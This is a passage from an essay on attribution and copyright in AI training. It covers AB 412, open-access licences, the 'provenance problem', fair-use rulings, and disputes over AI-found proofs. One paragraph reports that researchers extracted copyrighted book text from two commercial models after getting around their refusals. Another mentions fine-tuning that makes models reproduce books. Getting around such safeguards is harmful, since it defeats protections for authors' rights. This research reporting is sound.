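Neither law lets authors find out whether a developer used a particular work. A second California bill, AB 412, would have let some of them do so. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025 with the support of artists' and voice actors' associations and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. CalMatters' *AB 412* sets out the bill's successive versions. Early versions would have required developers to document every copyrighted work they knew they had used and, within seven days of an owner's request, to provide a list of that owner's works. Later versions covered mainly works registered with the U.S. Copyright Office and allowed 30 days.

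The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called this task impossible. In its letter of 1 June 2026, EFF (2026) explained that the Copyright Office offers no way to search its records in bulk. Owners can also register a work after a developer has searched for it, and the office accepts group registrations of photographs or newspapers that contain little information about each item. A single website may hold millions of posts and pictures with no reliable sign of who owns them. EFF argued that large companies could at least try to comply, but independent developers might give up.

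The sponsors replied a week later at a state Senate hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). Tim Friedlander, head of the National Association of Voice Actors, compared training data to a supply chain and pointed out that aerospace companies track billions of parts. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, testified that software for finding identical or very similar files is standard in the data storage industry, and gave the senators a working example.

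Zhao's evidence addresses only part of EFF's objection. Software can find two copies of a photograph among billions of files, but it cannot determine who owns the photograph or whether anyone has registered it. The senators dealt with that problem the same day by removing the duty to catalogue works. Under the amended bill, owners would come forward with their registration numbers, and the developer would search its data for their works. Nobody would have to check the whole web against the copyright register, so most of EFF's argument no longer applied. EFF's representative said the group was still reviewing the change.

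Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, told the hearing that any matching method loose enough to catch altered copies will also flag works that are not copies, while a stricter one will miss some altered copies. The amended bill did not require owners to supply a copy in a form that could be used for training, so a developer might have had to find the text elsewhere before looking for matches. Mistakes could have been expensive, since each day without the required answer counted as a separate violation worth at least $1,000. The bill's author later agreed to give developers 30 days to correct a violation before an owner could sue.

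The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill was needed. EFF pointed to more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies as evidence that owners can already go to court. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that a lawsuit is currently the only way to find out whether a developer used a work, and that many artists cannot afford one. The number of lawsuits is weak evidence about artists who never sued. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that OpenAI representative Mark Gray had told lawmakers in December 2025 that they should not require such disclosure at all.

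The California Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 12 to 0 in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The Senate Appropriations Committee then blocked the bill by holding it on 13 August, according to the committee's *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026). The two-year session has since ended, so a lawmaker would have to introduce the bill again.

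Even if it had passed, AB 412 would probably not have helped the historian of the fishing village. A small regional journal may never have registered its articles, and the right to ask would belong to the copyright owner, who could well be the publisher. An owner who learned that the work had been used would have gained evidence for a lawsuit or a licensing deal, but the bill did not require developers to credit anyone.

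### What authors want, and those who asked only for credit

In a public consultation on how copyright law should treat AI training, Britain's government preferred to allow training unless the rightsholder opts out. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025) reports that of more than 11,500 responses, 88 percent favoured requiring a licence in all cases and 3 percent favoured the government's option. Dmitry Kochetkov, a research policy scholar, thinks the result looks like a public mandate for protecting authors.

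That goes too far, because people with a stake in the outcome are the most likely to answer a consultation, and campaigns can add to their numbers. The responses are good evidence that many rightsholders object strongly to unlicensed training, but poor evidence of what the average researcher thinks. Similarly, the supporters of AB 412 who came to the June hearing were mostly voice actors and visual artists who make a living by selling their work, and the only one who mentioned scholarly journals draws illustrations for them.

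Researchers on a university salary may want credit rather than payment, but the British options, as Kochetkov lists them, centred on permission and opt-outs. Many open-access authors have asked only for credit. They publish under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt a work, even commercially, as long as they name its author. It is disputed whether that condition legally binds a developer who trains on the work.

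Open-access authors differ from most other authors in this dispute because they have already allowed anyone to copy their work for free. They have little ground to complain that developers copied their articles without asking, but they can object that developers didn't credit them. Developers can't answer that objection by saying that negotiating with millions of owners is impossible or that paying them all would cost too much, because these authors require neither negotiation nor payment. A licence fee might satisfy a novelist, but it would not give open-access authors the credit they asked for.

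A *Nature* editorial, excerpted in The Living Library's *AI firms must play fair when they use academic data in training*, calls attribution "the currency by which science operates". It also describes attribution as impossible when a large commercial model draws on millions of sources for one answer. For tools used in science, it suggests retrieval, which would satisfy only those open-access authors whose papers the search finds.

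In a blog post about his article, *Copyright, GenAI, and the future of academic publishing* (2025), Kochetkov explains that Creative Commons licences work reasonably well between people but were not designed for machines that take in research on a huge scale. He sees promise in CC Signals, a Creative Commons project that would let authors attach machine-readable preferences to their work, including what they expect in return. But he doubts anyone could enforce these preferences, or apply them to the vast amount of work already published under the older licences.

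Kochetkov also wants authors to have the right to refuse the use of their work in training. He considers it technically infeasible to remove one work's influence from a trained model, so refusal would come too late for work that developers have already used. The right also suits open-access authors poorly, because they chose an open licence so that others would use their work. By refusing, they would lose one of those uses and still not be named.

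## Is an author wronged when a model learns from uncredited work?

Developers could depart from the scholarly custom of crediting sources without wronging anyone, since a model is not a scholar and most authors never notice any loss, but *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a commentary on AI in academic writing, argues that some authors do have a complaint. In its example, a researcher gives ChatGPT some fragments of an argument and gets back a coherent paragraph. It seems to express what the researcher was trying to say, so the researcher edits it lightly and adds it to the essay. The researcher doesn't know that the paragraph closely follows the ideas in an obscure paper, Smith (1975), which was in the training data. ChatGPT doesn't mention Smith and the researcher has never heard of her, so the essay gives her no credit.

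### The provenance problem

Earp and colleagues think the researcher's responsibility depends on how Smith's ideas reached the essay. If the researcher uploaded Smith's article, or a paper citing it, and didn't read it properly, the missing citation is ordinary carelessness and the AI is incidental. If the system retrieved the article, a record of the source exists, so a better tool or a more careful user could have supplied the reference. The hardest case is parametric memory, where no document appears on the screen, so nobody can tell from the paragraph that Smith's work influenced it. Earp and colleagues call this breakdown in the chain of credit the provenance problem.

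They don't accuse the researcher of plagiarism in the usual sense, because nobody can cite a source they don't know exists. But they think the main fault in plagiarism is that credit goes to the wrong person, which can happen without any intent to deceive. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, the wrongs people suffer as knowers. Readers of the essay take up Smith's ideas without attributing them to her.

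Those readers are also worse off without a citation. Suppose García (1978) found a subtle error in Smith's paper and Müller (1981) repaired the argument. The essay gives readers no reference that would lead them to either paper, so they may have to rediscover the error, or may build on it.

Scholars sometimes reproduce an idea they once read, believing it is their own, a mistake known as cryptomnesia. Earp and colleagues point out that even this innocent mistake involves two wrongs, because the writer receives undeserved credit and the original author misses credit she deserves.

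Disclosing the use of AI solves only the first problem. The researcher could append every prompt, ChatGPT's unedited text and a marked-up copy showing each later change. Readers would then know that much of the argument was not the researcher's own work, but they still wouldn't know about Smith, and the essay would add nothing to her citation count.

In *Provenance Anxiety*, the digital humanities scholar David Berry (2025) replies that scholars never had the complete chains of credit they now fear losing. Their ideas come from half-remembered reading and from conversations in classrooms and at conferences, and a full list of influences would be longer than the article. Berry also asks why scholars should declare their use of language models but not search engines, grammar checkers or reference managers, which shape their work too.

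The MacRobertses' study of missing references supports Berry's description. But Berry's conclusion that the provenance problem vanishes once scholars accept that complete attribution is impossible doesn't follow, because a scholar who can't cite everything may still owe a citation for the distinctive argument on which an essay depends. Search engines also differ from language models on this point, because a search engine that finds Smith's paper shows its title.

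*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) goes too far in the other direction. It infers that much recently published research contains "automated plagiarism", because many papers show signs of AI use and models do not attribute ideas accurately. But someone who uses a model to correct grammar may take no ideas from it. Earp and colleagues accept that much of what models write is too generic to have an identifiable source.

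### Is nobody to blame?

Earp and colleagues compare ChatGPT to a senior colleague who read Smith's paper decades ago and has forgotten it, but gives the researcher advice shaped by it. Here too, thanking the colleague does nothing for Smith. They see two differences in the AI case. First, a risk that arises occasionally in conversation arises regularly with a tool that many scholars use. Second, the researcher can pass some of the blame to the colleague, but not to a model, because a model is not a moral agent. Punishing it would be absurd, and an apology from it would mean nothing. Part of the blame therefore falls on no one. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap", where harm occurs but there is no obvious agent to blame.

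The two cases differ in scale, but they differ less in blame than they seem to. Few people would blame the colleague much for honestly forgetting where an idea came from, so even in the human case someone is wronged and hardly anyone is to blame. People can also owe a remedy without deserving blame. Someone who takes the wrong umbrella home by mistake still has to return it. Similarly, a researcher who hears about Smith after publication can owe her a correction, even if the omission was innocent.

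The gap shrinks further if the developer is responsible. People at the company decided whether to strip authors' names from the training text, whether the system looks things up before answering, and whether its answers show sources. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a study of how AI search tools cite websites, calls attribution "an engineering choice". It found such large differences between companies' products that it put them down to design, not technical limits.

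That evidence concerns answers based on web searches, where the system can record what it fetched. When an idea comes from what the model learned in training, no developer can yet reliably name its source, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for leaving Smith out of a particular answer. It is fairer to hold developers responsible for earlier decisions that made such omissions likely. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, similarly argue that a model cannot bear accountability for the choices of its developers and, later, its users.

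Authors Alliance (2026) held a workshop on attribution that included people who work closely with AI companies. Nobody there opposed attribution, but the organisers got the impression that companies were assigning their developers to other priorities. A company that knows its product separates ideas from their authors, and chooses to work on something else, is responsible for that choice. Earp and colleagues discuss developers in only one short paragraph, where they ask whether developers have a duty to improve attribution but don't answer the question.

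### Does a model learn as a reader does?

The strongest argument that developers owe authors nothing is that a model learns as a reader does. A historian reads hundreds of books, forgets most of their titles and writes better for having read them. Nobody expects the historian to pay again whenever one of those books comes to mind, or to cite every book that influenced their style. If a person may learn this way, perhaps a model may too.

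In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted a version of this argument in a case that authors brought against Anthropic. The authors themselves compared training a model on their books to using the books to teach a person to read and write, and argued that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup answered that authors cannot forbid anyone to learn from their books. He wrote that people may have to pay to get a book, but that making them pay each time they read it, remember it or draw on it in new writing would be "unthinkable". The authors also feared an explosion of competing works, but Alsup thought this was no different from complaining about "training schoolchildren to write well".

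Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court called this comparison with children learning to write an "inapt analogy" in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He wrote that training a model creates a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. Both judges still ruled for the developers on training itself, Chhabria because the plaintiffs had presented no evidence of such competition.

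In *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, also calls the schoolchildren comparison absurd because of AI's speed, scale and ability to memorise. Scale matters to Smith, because a forgetful colleague passes her idea to a few people, while a popular model can give it to anyone who asks. But scale increases benefits as well as harms. In considering the purpose of Meta's copying, Chhabria contrasted a professor who copies a book for one student with a company that builds a tool anyone can use to write or program, and this difference between a model and a reader counted in Meta's favour.

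Training differs from reading more clearly in that it requires copying. Alsup assumed that models memorise books by compressing copies of them, but stressed that nobody had accused Anthropic of showing users infringing text. In the Meta case, even prompts designed to extract the authors' writing produced no more than 50 words from any of their books. A complaint about copying wouldn't help Smith, whose objection is about ideas.

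Meta also argued that it had used the books only for their functional elements, not to capitalise on their creative expression. Chhabria disagreed, because word choice, word order and grammar are how people express their ideas, and training a model requires good examples of them. A searchable database of books, by contrast, would work just as well if the books were gibberish.

A model may also replace the authors it learned from, which a single reader seldom does. Chhabria expected AI-written biographies of Lyndon Johnson to do little harm to Robert Caro's famous one but to take sales from lesser-known rivals. He was less sure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. These were predictions, and Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) replied that AI had so far tended to enhance human work more than replace it. A little-known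 journal article has few sales to lose, and its author loses a reader only if someone who got the idea from a chatbot would otherwise have found the article.

Commercial gain is only a limited difference between models and human readers. Meta forecast that generative AI would bring it $460 billion to $1.4 trillion in revenue over ten years, but lawyers and engineers also earn their living from what they have read and don't send a share to textbook authors. Profit alone does not create a debt, though it weakens the excuse that developers could not afford to pay one. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology.

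The comparison with a reader is therefore a good argument against charging for ideas but a much weaker one against requiring credit, because readers who publish have to name the sources of the distinctive ideas they use. A scholar who has read Smith and repeats her argument can't excuse the missing citation by saying that everyone learns from reading. A chatbot's answer is often closer to conversation, where people routinely leave out their sources. But when a user puts that answer into a published essay, someone has to credit the sources of its distinctive ideas, as a human reader would have had to.

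### Labour, reciprocity and consent

Even if a model may learn from books freely, the books' authors might deserve a share of what their labour helped to produce. Meta's staff knew this labour was valuable. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and the head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

If the labour argument covers ideas, it implies that teachers, manufacturers and other scholars also wrong an author when they profit from ideas the author worked hard to produce. Yet scholarship depends on their freedom to do so, which they have because ideas belong to no one. The argument is more convincing where a developer needs the writing itself, as Meta did. Scholars have traditionally expected recognition in return for their ideas.

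Another objection is that one work's influence is tiny. *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), by the legal scholar Matthew Sag, argues that any single work contributes approximately nothing to a collection of trillions of tokens. The *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. If a $1 billion fund paid the sources of Olmo 3's main training mix by length, a 10,000-token article would earn about $1.70.

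But many tiny contributions can add up to something nobody could have built without them. Anthropic argued that the effect of one book it had not bought was too small to consider, and Alsup replied that a court has to ask what would happen if such conduct were generally acceptable. He was discussing pirated copies, which he treated separately from training, but the reasoning also applies to a moral claim. Authors as a group may deserve something even if hardly any would bother to collect their share.

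A work can also have almost no influence on the whole model but a large influence on one answer. The fishing article may be the only text in the training data that explains the lottery as insurance. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that when a fact comes from several sources, they share credit in proportion to their contributions. By that rule, the historian might deserve most of the credit for the insurance explanation and almost none for the model's fluency in English.

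Reciprocity is another reason to think that developers owe something. People who benefit from a practice of sharing should help sustain it, and scholars do this partly by acknowledging one another. Authors Alliance lists such acknowledgement among the purposes of attribution and describes a citation as a way of saying "I could not have done this without your contribution." Developers use what scholars share but mostly don't acknowledge them. Todd Carpenter warned in The Scholarly Kitchen that breaking the link between claims and their sources could weaken authors' motivation to share results. He offers no evidence that this has happened, and academics who must publish to win promotion would probably keep publishing.

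Developers can reply that they give something back, since scholars use their tools and can download models such as Llama for free. Companies in other industries have also long used published research without contributing any. This is a fair reply to a demand for money, but a useful chatbot does not help an uncredited author get a job. Reciprocity also creates an obligation to the community of people who share knowledge, and a developer could meet much of it by releasing data or funding archives, without paying or naming the historian.

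The argument from consent is that authors who published before anyone had heard of language models cannot have agreed to their work being used for training. The historian of the fishing village, for instance, wrote for people to read. One objection is that publication always leads to uses the author didn't foresee. Authors can't stop critics from attacking their ideas or later scholars from applying them in fields that didn't yet exist, and research would suffer if they could. The consent argument is stronger for authors who published on the understanding that users would name them, as those using CC BY licences did.

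Consent and credit can also conflict. Participants at the Authors Alliance workshop described a model trained on Icelandic works with the authors' names left in. The model became very good at imitating individual authors, which they did not want, so removing their names would have served them better. An author might reasonably want credit when a model repeats their idea but not want their name attached to every page of training text.

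### An idea the model would have produced anyway

Earp and colleagues admit that they can't be sure Smith's paper influenced the paragraph at all. A model may repeat the Bible word for word because the text appears so often in its training data. A paper well known in its field, which they call Jones (2005), probably contributes to an answer that reflects its main ideas. An obscure paper like Smith's has a much weaker connection to any one answer, and the model might have arrived at the same idea by chance. They therefore think Jones has a more direct complaint than Smith.

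Suppose the historian of the fishing village is in Smith's position. The training data also includes many works about farmers who scatter their plots so that one bad field cannot ruin them. A developer trains two versions of a model, one with the fishing article and one without, and asks each 100 times why a village would draw lots for fishing grounds. Both give the insurance explanation about 80 times. The article made no visible difference, because a model can apply what it learned about farming to fishing. A scholar then gets the explanation from the version trained on the article and publishes it without mentioning the historian.

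If credit depends on influence, the historian has little to complain about. But *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, replies to Earp and colleagues that academic citations don't track influence. They follow the rule of priority, which credits whoever published an idea first, even if others later reached it independently. Physicists speak of Yang–Mills theory because Yang and Mills published it, although Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea earlier and Yang may have known of his work. By this rule, the scholar should cite the historian regardless of how much the historian's work influenced the model.

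| View | What the scholar owes the historian | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Credit follows influence | Nothing, because the article made no difference | Nothing for this answer |
| Credit follows priority | A citation, once the scholar knows about the article | Nothing directly, since the rule applies to people who publish |
| A model learns as a reader does | Whatever anyone who publishes the idea would owe | Nothing beyond lawful access to the article |
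| Labour deserves a return | Nothing, because the answer did not depend on the historian's work | At most a tiny share of what the whole model earns |
| Sharing calls for reciprocity | A reasonable search, and a citation if it finds the article | A contribution to the community, not to the historian in particular |
| New uses need consent | Nothing | An answer to the complaint that it used the article without asking |

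The priority rule is practical because the scholar can follow it without knowing how the model produced the answer. The rule doesn't make the scholar a plagiarist, since a person who has never come across the historian's idea has not appropriated it. It also doesn't entitle the historian to money. Not all scholars accept the rule. A commenter on the post prefers to cite whatever will help readers most, which is often a review article instead of the original source.

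### What users can do

Many journals already ask authors to disclose their use of AI. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of 100 journals in that field require it. Johnson (2026), in *Provenance, Not Prohibition*, complains that authors often ignore such rules. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* (Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 20 bioethics journals, which found that only 12 of more than 1,000 papers published in 2024 mentioned AI use or non-use. It also cites experiments in which people trusted writing less or rated it lower when they knew that AI had helped. Such reactions give honest authors a reason not to disclose their use of AI. In *Putting the pencil down*, a co-editor of a veterinary journal concedes that editors can ask about AI but cannot assess whether the answers are true.

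Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues want every paper to carry a short declaration that the authors used no AI, used it only for copyediting, or used it more substantially, in which case they describe how. They oppose making authors submit all their prompts. Prompt logs might help a reviewer notice a borrowed idea, but they could run to thousands of pages, and a dishonest author could leave them out. Researchers might also explore ideas less freely if they expected others to read their prompts. Human colleagues can also pass on ideas whose sources they have forgotten, and journals don't require records of those conversations. These are good reasons, especially since even a complete log might not contain Smith's name.

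Searching for earlier work helps Smith more, because it is the only one of these duties that can lead to a citation. Earp and colleagues suggest that scholars treat AI text as a draft, run it through plagiarism software and look for similar work with academic search tools such as Scite and Elicit. Plagiarism software mainly finds matching words, so it will often miss an idea in new wording. Asking the model for its sources is risky too, because it may invent them. The user has to find Smith's paper and read it, and the search may also turn up García's objection.

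Some rules require more than a search. *AI and authorship*, a set of journal norms, tells authors to ensure that plagiarism and misattribution "have not occurred", and Radu and Rocher want researchers to ensure that ideas are credited to their original authors. Nobody can guarantee this for an idea that came from a model's parametric memory, because even a careful search can miss an article in a small regional journal. A reasonable duty would depend on how much the idea matters. A paper's central argument deserves a few hours of searching databases, while a linking sentence needs no search. Johnson recommends combining disclosure with explicit verification, which authors could do by stating where they searched and for what.

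In *Forget Plagiarism*, Julian Savulescu and Udo Schüklenk argue for giving up the concept of plagiarism, which they consider "functionally obsolete" because AI can reword a stolen text until no software detects it. They would instead have authors state what is original in their work and what they contributed. But an offence doesn't stop being wrong because it has become hard to prove, and an author can't honestly claim originality without first looking for earlier work.

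If the search misses the article and the historian later writes to point it out, the scholar can still add a correction and cite the article next time. According to 4gravitons, authors who leave out the first source of an idea can expect emails asking for a citation.

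## How well do AI systems credit the work their answers draw on?

A careful user has to do more searching the more often AI systems repeat other people's work without crediting it. Researchers can measure this fairly well for long passages, because software can match the words against the original. Borrowed ideas are harder to count, because someone who knows the earlier work has to recognise them.

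### Long passages from books

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book four commercial models would reproduce from what they had memorized in training. The researchers ran the experiments in August and September 2025 and counted only long stretches of nearly exact text, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance. They extracted 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok supplied the text on request, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got around their safeguards.

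A famous novel is an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that earlier research had shown an open model could reproduce at length. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. They used different settings for each model and make no claim about which one is most prone to copying. These percentages may not apply to the much newer models released since.

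*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that the models it tested had memorised far more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, and that larger models generally memorised more. Using 81 test books, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training can make GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce passages from books. A model that doesn't normally repeat a book may therefore still be able to.

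These experiments matter more for copyright than for credit, because anyone who asks for the text of Harry Potter already knows who wrote it. An author would lose credit if a sentence from the fishing article appeared in an answer about village customs, where the user has no reason to suspect that it came from a particular source. None of these studies measures how often that happens. It probably happens rarely with an article that appeared on only one or two websites, and plagiarism software could find the match if its database includes the article.

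### Borrowed ideas in research proposals

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research documents for ideas borrowed from earlier work without credit. The experts worked in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents, all new research proposals, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that two earlier research teams had published to show what AI could do.

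Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume that each document was plagiarized and to search for the source. A document scored 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, 4 if it took a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit, and 1 if it was completely new. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to check the scores of 4 and 5.

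Those authors confirmed such scores for 12 of the 50 documents (24 percent). The total rises to 18 (36 percent) when it includes the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. The experts considered only two documents completely new.

One of the showcased proposals was for a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Its "resonance graph" corresponded to what a 2023 paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix, and the rest of its method also followed that paper. The paper's authors confirmed the match. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the proposal for novelty and feasibility without noticing the match.

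The main weakness of the 24 percent figure is that the experts had no human-written proposals to judge under the same instructions. People who expect plagiarism will probably find more of it in human work too, so the study cannot show that AI systems borrow more than researchers do. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier paper lowered an expert's score by two points or more. They stood to gain credit from a match. Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is higher, because the experts had limited time to search. But the study covered one field, and mostly one model that Anthropic has long since replaced. It is good evidence that uncredited borrowing happens, but weaker evidence of how often it happens now.

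It also doesn't separate what the model memorized in training from what it was given in the prompt. The program that produced the 36 new proposals first fetched related papers through Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and generated ideas with those papers in the prompt. If one of those papers was the source of a proposal, the program already had its title and could have cited it.

The program also tried to remove unoriginal proposals by searching for similar papers and comparing each proposal with the closest ten, but it discarded only about 1 percent of proposals this way. To see why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 88.8 percent of the copies when given the original paper, but only 51.3 percent when it had to find the paper through Semantic Scholar, so finding the right paper is evidently harder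 than recognising the copying with both texts at hand. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 copies they were tested on.

### Erdős problems that already had answers

A more recent test comes from mathematics, where volunteers now look for an earlier proof whenever someone announces that AI has solved a problem. Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands in papers and letters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems on a website in 2023. A problem listed there as open may already have an answer in a paper Bloom hasn't seen.

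In October 2025, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to look for such papers. They report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that it found published solutions to ten problems the site did not mark as solved. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found references that contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post, but The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers had made the same claim.

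GPT-5 had led people to ten papers whose results the site had missed, but Weil's post left out their authors. Searches like this have restored a good deal of credit. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by finding earlier literature.

Other announcements failed because nobody had found the earlier answer in time. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. Problem 397, which AI had also supposedly solved, was a question from China's 2012 selection test for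 the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

Barreto and Price had more success in January with Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that KoishiChan, a forum member who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one and found none. According to the paper, an earlier solution may still exist.

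*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a public wiki of AI work on Erdős problems. The wiki lists 57 results that AI systems reached without significant human help and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. It lists another 24 for which somebody later found such work, so about 30 percent of the results that at first seemed new had some precedent. This share could rise, because volunteers may yet find earlier answers to some of the 57. The problems are also neglected ones, so the share may be lower in fields where researchers keep better track of what they have solved.

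When a Google DeepMind team ran its Gemini model on 700 of Bloom's open problems, the team itself searched for earlier answers. *From Solvers to Research* credits the team with five apparently new solutions and eight old ones that it found in the literature. Quanta Magazine reports four new and nine old, perhaps because an earlier answer to one problem turned up later.

These cases do not show that the models copied, since a model could well solve a problem independently if standard methods are enough. Under the rule of priority, the earlier work should be cited either way, and KoishiChan's method of finding the earlier author works without access to the training data.

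### Who gets named when AI finds a proof

Researchers also have to decide how to divide the credit for new results among the AI system, its developer, the people who used it and the researchers whose earlier work it drew on. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) is an unusually clear example. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For n numbers, the method taught in algorithms classes takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody had lowered the exponent. The paper proves that about n^1.9992 steps are enough.

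Its abstract says that Claude discovered the central algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it, and they take full responsibility for the paper. They also explain where the method comes from, so readers can see what Claude added to earlier work. In 1982, Don Coppersmith published a fast way to multiply long, thin tables of numbers, using an identity by Arnold Schönhage. Coppersmith's method computes every entry of the resulting table, while the new algorithm skips operations that contribute only to entries nobody needs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams add in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

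This is much better than what happened to Smith in the ChatGPT example, where nobody recognised her argument. Specialists can recognise Coppersmith's method in the algorithm, even if they don't know which documents influenced Claude. An obscure source would be harder to recognise, and a user without specialist training might not have known where to look.

Later citations will be less precise about credit than the abstract. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), a follow-up, lists the paper under the names of its two human authors, as the usual format requires, and citation indexes will do the same. Claude has no career that a citation could help, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams may receive more credit than they claimed.

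OpenAI handled authorship differently in May 2026, when its model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. The paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. The blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that one of the blog's writers had named the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the result was an achievement of the whole company. The post agrees with him about this paper. It also notes that most publishers do not accept AI tools as authors because a tool cannot take responsibility. A company can take responsibility, but readers learn little from its name about who did what.

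Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and contributes to Bloom's site, told Quanta Magazine that his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI" because he did not come up with their ideas. He simplifies and generalises what the model produces, much as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did with Claude's algorithm.

The most serious complaints about uncredited work followed OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether their solutions can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI showed that they can and checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

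A few hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published a statement about related results that he and Levent Alpöge had obtained with much help from AI models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed "A worried Belgian researcher", praises Buckmaster for crediting the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years studying how an outside force can make fluid equations blow up. The essay contrasts this with OpenAI's manuscript, which again lists the company as its only author. Readers cannot tell from that name who supplied the strategy or what the employees and the agents each did.

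Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that Buckmaster and Alpöge say their work may have influenced OpenAI's result without attribution. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI has denied all allegations about the proof's origins. Outsiders can hardly settle such a dispute, because only the company can inspect its model's training data and its agents' records.

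Part of the dispute doesn't depend on those records. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa published their work, so by the rule of priority anyone who takes the same route should cite them. But if a company used drafts that a mathematician had typed into its tool, a citation would not make up for it, because the mathematician had not yet chosen to publish them.

Voss also reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September criticising AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification and attribution. A group of 17 people had already drawn up the Leiden Declaration over eight months, after a workshop in September 2025. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and put effort into proper attribution, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*. Leiden University (2026)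 adds that it calls for collaborations with industry to meet the same standards as academic research. The group also objects to developers using mathematicians' work without consent to train systems for warfare or mass surveillance, The Next Web reports. The declaration is voluntary and had 37 verified signatories on its first day.

AI companies can give detailed credit when they reuse identifiable files, because a programmer who copies a file knows where it came from. Anthropic produced a mostly machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, about 13 million lines long. According to the write-up, 106 of the files are adapted, with credit, from two earlier projects, one of them at Imperial College London.

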